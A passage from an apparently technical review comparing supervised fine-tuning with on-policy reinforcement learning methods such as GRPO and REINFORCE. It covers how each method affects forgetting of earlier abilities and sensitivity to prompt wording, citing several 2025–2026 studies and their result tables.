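The argument has a bigger problem, which is that forward and reverse KL usually aim at different targets. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a similar two-peak model. Let $w=\sigma(\phi)$ be the weight on the old peak. Under SFT, it changes according to

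$$\dot\phi=\mathbb{E}[r_0(Y)]-w$$

where $r_0(Y)$ is the probability that training example $Y$ came from the old peak. If every example clearly belongs to the new task, $r_0$ is close to zero and the old weight shrinks until nothing is left. If 20% of the examples show old behavior, the weight settles at 20%. SFT's forgetting in this model therefore comes from leaving old behavior out of the data, and replaying some of it prevents the collapse. RL's target already includes the old behavior, because $\pi^*$ starts from the reference model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also points out that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the direction.

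The equation for RL also requires a KL penalty, since $\pi^*$ is undefined when $\beta$ is zero. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and still saw little forgetting. In the language model experiments in *Retaining by Doing*, removing the penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. These runs suggest that sampling from the model itself matters more than the direction of KL, though the direction is still a useful way to picture what happens. The simulations have no prompts, so they can't show how rewording a prompt would affect either method.

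### On-policy data or wrong answers?

GRPO differs from SFT both in training on the model's current responses and in learning from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these by training on science questions with four methods:

| | Current model's responses | Another model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Learns from right answers only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |

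SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. 1–0 REINFORCE samples from the current model and trains only on the correct responses. Models trained with 1–0 REINFORCE stayed close to the original model and forgot little, as with GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. This is good evidence that on-policy data protect old abilities, even without training on incorrect responses.

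Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't score each response relative to the rest of its group. When correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, REINFORCE also learns only from the correct ones.

| Gain on trained task, then drop elsewhere | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
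| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned less than SFT, which may partly explain why it forgot less. That doesn't explain the last row, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT on Countdown and lost nothing elsewhere, while SFT lost 29 points. GRPO's extra components, which include lowering the probability of wrong answers, mostly helped models learn the new task.

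The samples apparently have to be fresh. SFT on the original model's own answers still caused severe forgetting in several cases, but forgetting was mild or absent when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This method, Iterative-SFT, matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers. It is also practical, since sampling once per pass is much more efficient than sampling at every step. But the ordinary SFT models saw the same answers twice, so repetition may explain some of the difference.

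*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to tokens where the model is almost certain of one continuation and the training example has another. Ordinary SFT data contain many of these conflicts, but a model's own responses contain few, because it seldom samples a token to which it assigns a very low probability. Leaving the conflicting tokens out of the SFT loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. This explains why training on another model's solutions can do so much damage. It does not easily explain the severe forgetting after SFT on a model's own answers, which should contain few conflicts at the start of training.

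The match between student and teacher may matter for the same reason. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B-Base. The fine-tuned Qwen model beat the RL models on a set of graduate-level science questions. However, the Gemma model was already instruction-tuned, so it also had more to forget.

*Retaining by Doing* includes one test that is closer to ordinary use, AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with GPT-4's. Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. The zero suggests that the SFT model was answering in an unusable form, perhaps the one it used for number puzzles. Each AlpacaEval request is a single message, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle a dialogue,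 although the paper calls it a test of conversation.

### Can SFT catch up with the same prompts and checker?

On-policy data might also help a model learn the new task. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using the same prompts and checking program for both. Qwen3-4B-Base had to apply several filters and operations to a range of integers and report one number. Each training set had at most 100 problems. GRPO sampled 19,200 responses during training, while rejection sampling drew 192 responses per problem from the original model and kept the correct ones.

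The "curated" set contained the problems that the original model solved in some but not all of eight attempts, which are the ones GRPO can learn from at the start. An out-of-distribution test used wider ranges and six to eight steps instead of two to five. Responses that reached the length limit counted as wrong.

| Training | Main test | Out-of-distribution test | Out-of-distribution responses cut off |
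|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
| Rejection sampling, easy problems | 65.9% | 25.5% | 10.5% |
| Rejection sampling, mixed problems | 69.6% | 27.3% | 12.2% |
| Rejection sampling, curated problems | 66.9% | 28.5% | 14.8% |
| Three rounds of rejection sampling, curated | 70.1% | 28.8% | 15.0% |
| GRPO, easy problems | 74.3% | 33.8% | 26.2% |
| GRPO, mixed problems | 78.8% | 30.8% | 47.5% |
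| GRPO, curated problems | 77.8% | 31.5% | 34.8% |

On the main test, GRPO beat rejection sampling by 8.4 points with easy problems, 9.2 with mixed ones and 10.9 with curated ones. Poor tuning of rejection sampling probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chaudhry tried nine configurations of it on each problem set and only one of GRPO. GRPO would still lead even if every cut-off GRPO response were wrong and every cut-off rejection sampling response were right.

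The out-of-distribution leads were 8.3, 3.5 and 3.0 points, and the 95% intervals for the last two include zero. Chaudhry draws no conclusion from them because GRPO's responses were longer and the length limit cut off many of them. In a later run with twice the limit, GRPO's lead with curated problems grew to 11.5 points (interval 6.0 to 17.0). That makes a real advantage likely, although Chaudhry decided on this run after seeing the first results. The test made the problems longer but kept the prompt's general wording, so it measures generalization to harder problems.

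Selecting the curated problems did not help rejection sampling, which goes against Lu and colleagues' view that RL's advantage comes from filtering out problems of the wrong difficulty. However, Lu's SFT runs used correct labels from a dataset, while Chaudhry's used the model's own solutions. Sampling again from the improved model over three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, about 30%. But this version also trained on more samples and for more steps, and running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

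The other 7.7 points could come from learning from wrong answers, comparing answers within a group, refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate or more samples. The rejection-sampling data also contained few hard problems (595 of 7,961 responses in the mixed set). Hard problems accounted for most of GRPO's gain, so a dataset with equal numbers of easy and hard problems might have narrowed the gap.

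GRPO made the models succeed more consistently at problems they could already solve sometimes. With random sampling, 42.5% of the original model's responses were correct, compared with 70% to 77% after GRPO. But given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 98% of a subset and the GRPO models about 96%. Formatting explains part of the gain in accuracy, since a control run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 60%. The study measured consistency over repeated runs of the same prompt and did not test whether it extended to other wordings.

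### What RL adds after good demonstrations

Rejection sampling trains a model only on answers it already produces. Demonstrations from other sources can contain knowledge the model lacks, and when they do, RL may add little after training on them.

Sagtani and Garg (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The model read the settings and logs of a failed AI training job, then named the fault, calculated quantities such as the true batch size and corrected the settings. A program graded its answers and gave partial credit. The 1,200 demonstrations came from the same generator as the test tasks, so their answers were perfect.

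| Average score | Before training | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 30.9 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 32.5 |
| Out of distribution | 34.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 37.0 |

The main comparison covered only the harder kinds of task. SFT added more than 51 points on both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. GRPO after SFT added another 0.22 points in distribution (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points out of distribution (0.02 to 0.68).

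Of the experiments in this section, this out-of-distribution test comes closest to testing wording, because it presented tasks in ways absent from training, though it also varied the tasks themselves. SFT's gain was almost the same on both tests, so the SFT model was already robust to this change and RL could add little robustness. However, the change was fairly mild, since all the tasks came from one generator.

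Sagtani and Garg suggest that RL added so little because the remaining errors were systematic. The SFT model got the same score in all three test runs on more than half of the tasks it hadn't fully solved, and GRPO can't learn from identical scores. The explanation fits the data, but they did not test it by creating tasks with less predictable errors.

The 0.33-point gain is weaker evidence than its interval suggests. The interval reflects the choice of test tasks but not variation between training runs. Each method was run only once, so a repeat could have produced no gain. The RL run also lasted just 60 steps at a low learning rate, and a longer run could have produced a larger gain. The more reliable finding is that excellent demonstrations left RL very little to add in a short run.

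### What RL restores after too much SFT

RL has more to do when SFT has gone on too long. Jin and colleagues followed up their card game experiments with a more realistic one, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on a large set of reasoning examples and then with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on mathematics. They compared three points in training on six benchmarks outside mathematics, including these three:

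| | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |

RL recovered 85% of the average loss, which supports the paper's claim that RL restores what SFT has damaged. But it recovered only 2% of the loss in instruction following, the ability most relevant to changed prompts. With Qwen2.5-3B, it recovered 36% of the average loss and 16% of the loss on IFEval. An improvement in the average is therefore weak evidence that a model has regained its ability to follow its prompt.

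Jin and colleagues give two reasons why RL can undo some of the damage. Many hands in the card game have several correct formulas, and SFT lowers the probability of every formula except the one in its data, while RL rewards any correct formula. RL also needs a mix of successes and failures, and in the Llama card game runs it helped only when the SFT checkpoint solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training-rule hands.

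They also looked for the damage in the model's parameters. Each parameter matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a strength. Resetting the strengths to their values from before the forgetting had almost no effect. Resetting some of the directions restored part of Llama's lost accuracy under the new rule but did little for Qwen. A version of SFT that avoids rotating the most important directions kept more of this accuracy. The finding agrees with the ParityMNIST result that the size of a parameter change predicts forgetting poorly.

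### Why less forgetting doesn't settle the question

These experiments are good evidence that on-policy data reduce forgetting, but they don't show that RL makes a model less sensitive to wording, because the original model may be sensitive too. A model that never changed would have a distance of zero from the original and forget nothing, but it would keep every weakness it started with. In Choi's search task, for example, staying close to the original Qwen3-1.7B would have preserved its sensitivity to wording, which SFT greatly reduced.

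A model can also forget more while becoming less sensitive to wording. For example, it could lose every other skill and still do its one remaining task however the prompt is worded. Chatterjee and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions and found that SFT made models less sensitive in some experiments and more sensitive in others. Results for preference training are also mixed. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a question accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from Llama 2-Chat, an older model trained with both SFT and RL from human feedback, than in answers from its base version. Because the model had both kinds of training, the result doesn't show that RL was responsible.

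Another problem is that Shenfeld and colleagues measured the model's distance from the original on prompts from the new task, which doesn't directly show how far apart the two are when the same request is worded differently. A model can stay close to the original under the training template and behave very differently under another one. Lin and colleagues saw a similar problem when a KL penalty on the training prompts failed to stop Qwen from ignoring the new names of the Sokoban moves.

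Forgetting could plausibly reduce stability by weakening a model's ability to follow instructions. Most of these models have this ability before fine-tuning, and a model that loses it will fail when a prompt changes the rules or the required format. The Sokoban models lost it during SFT. Preserving it should help with prompts that change the task, but it won't necessarily help with paraphrases, since a model can answer those correctly while ignoring the instruction.

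The case is even weaker for conversations. Untrained models guess too early and stick to their guesses, so a method that keeps a model close to its starting point could easily preserve those habits. RLSTA avoids this by keeping the model close to its good single-turn behavior while letting it move away from its bad behavior in conversation.

To test directly whether on-policy data explain stability as well as forgetting, researchers could train four copies of one model on the same task, one each with SFT, Iterative-SFT, REINFORCE and GRPO, until all four did equally well. They could then measure each copy's accuracy and its distance from the original model on paraphrased prompts, on prompts with changed rules and in sharded conversations. If on-policy data do explain stability, the Iterative-SFT copy should be about as stable as the GRPO copy in all three conditions.
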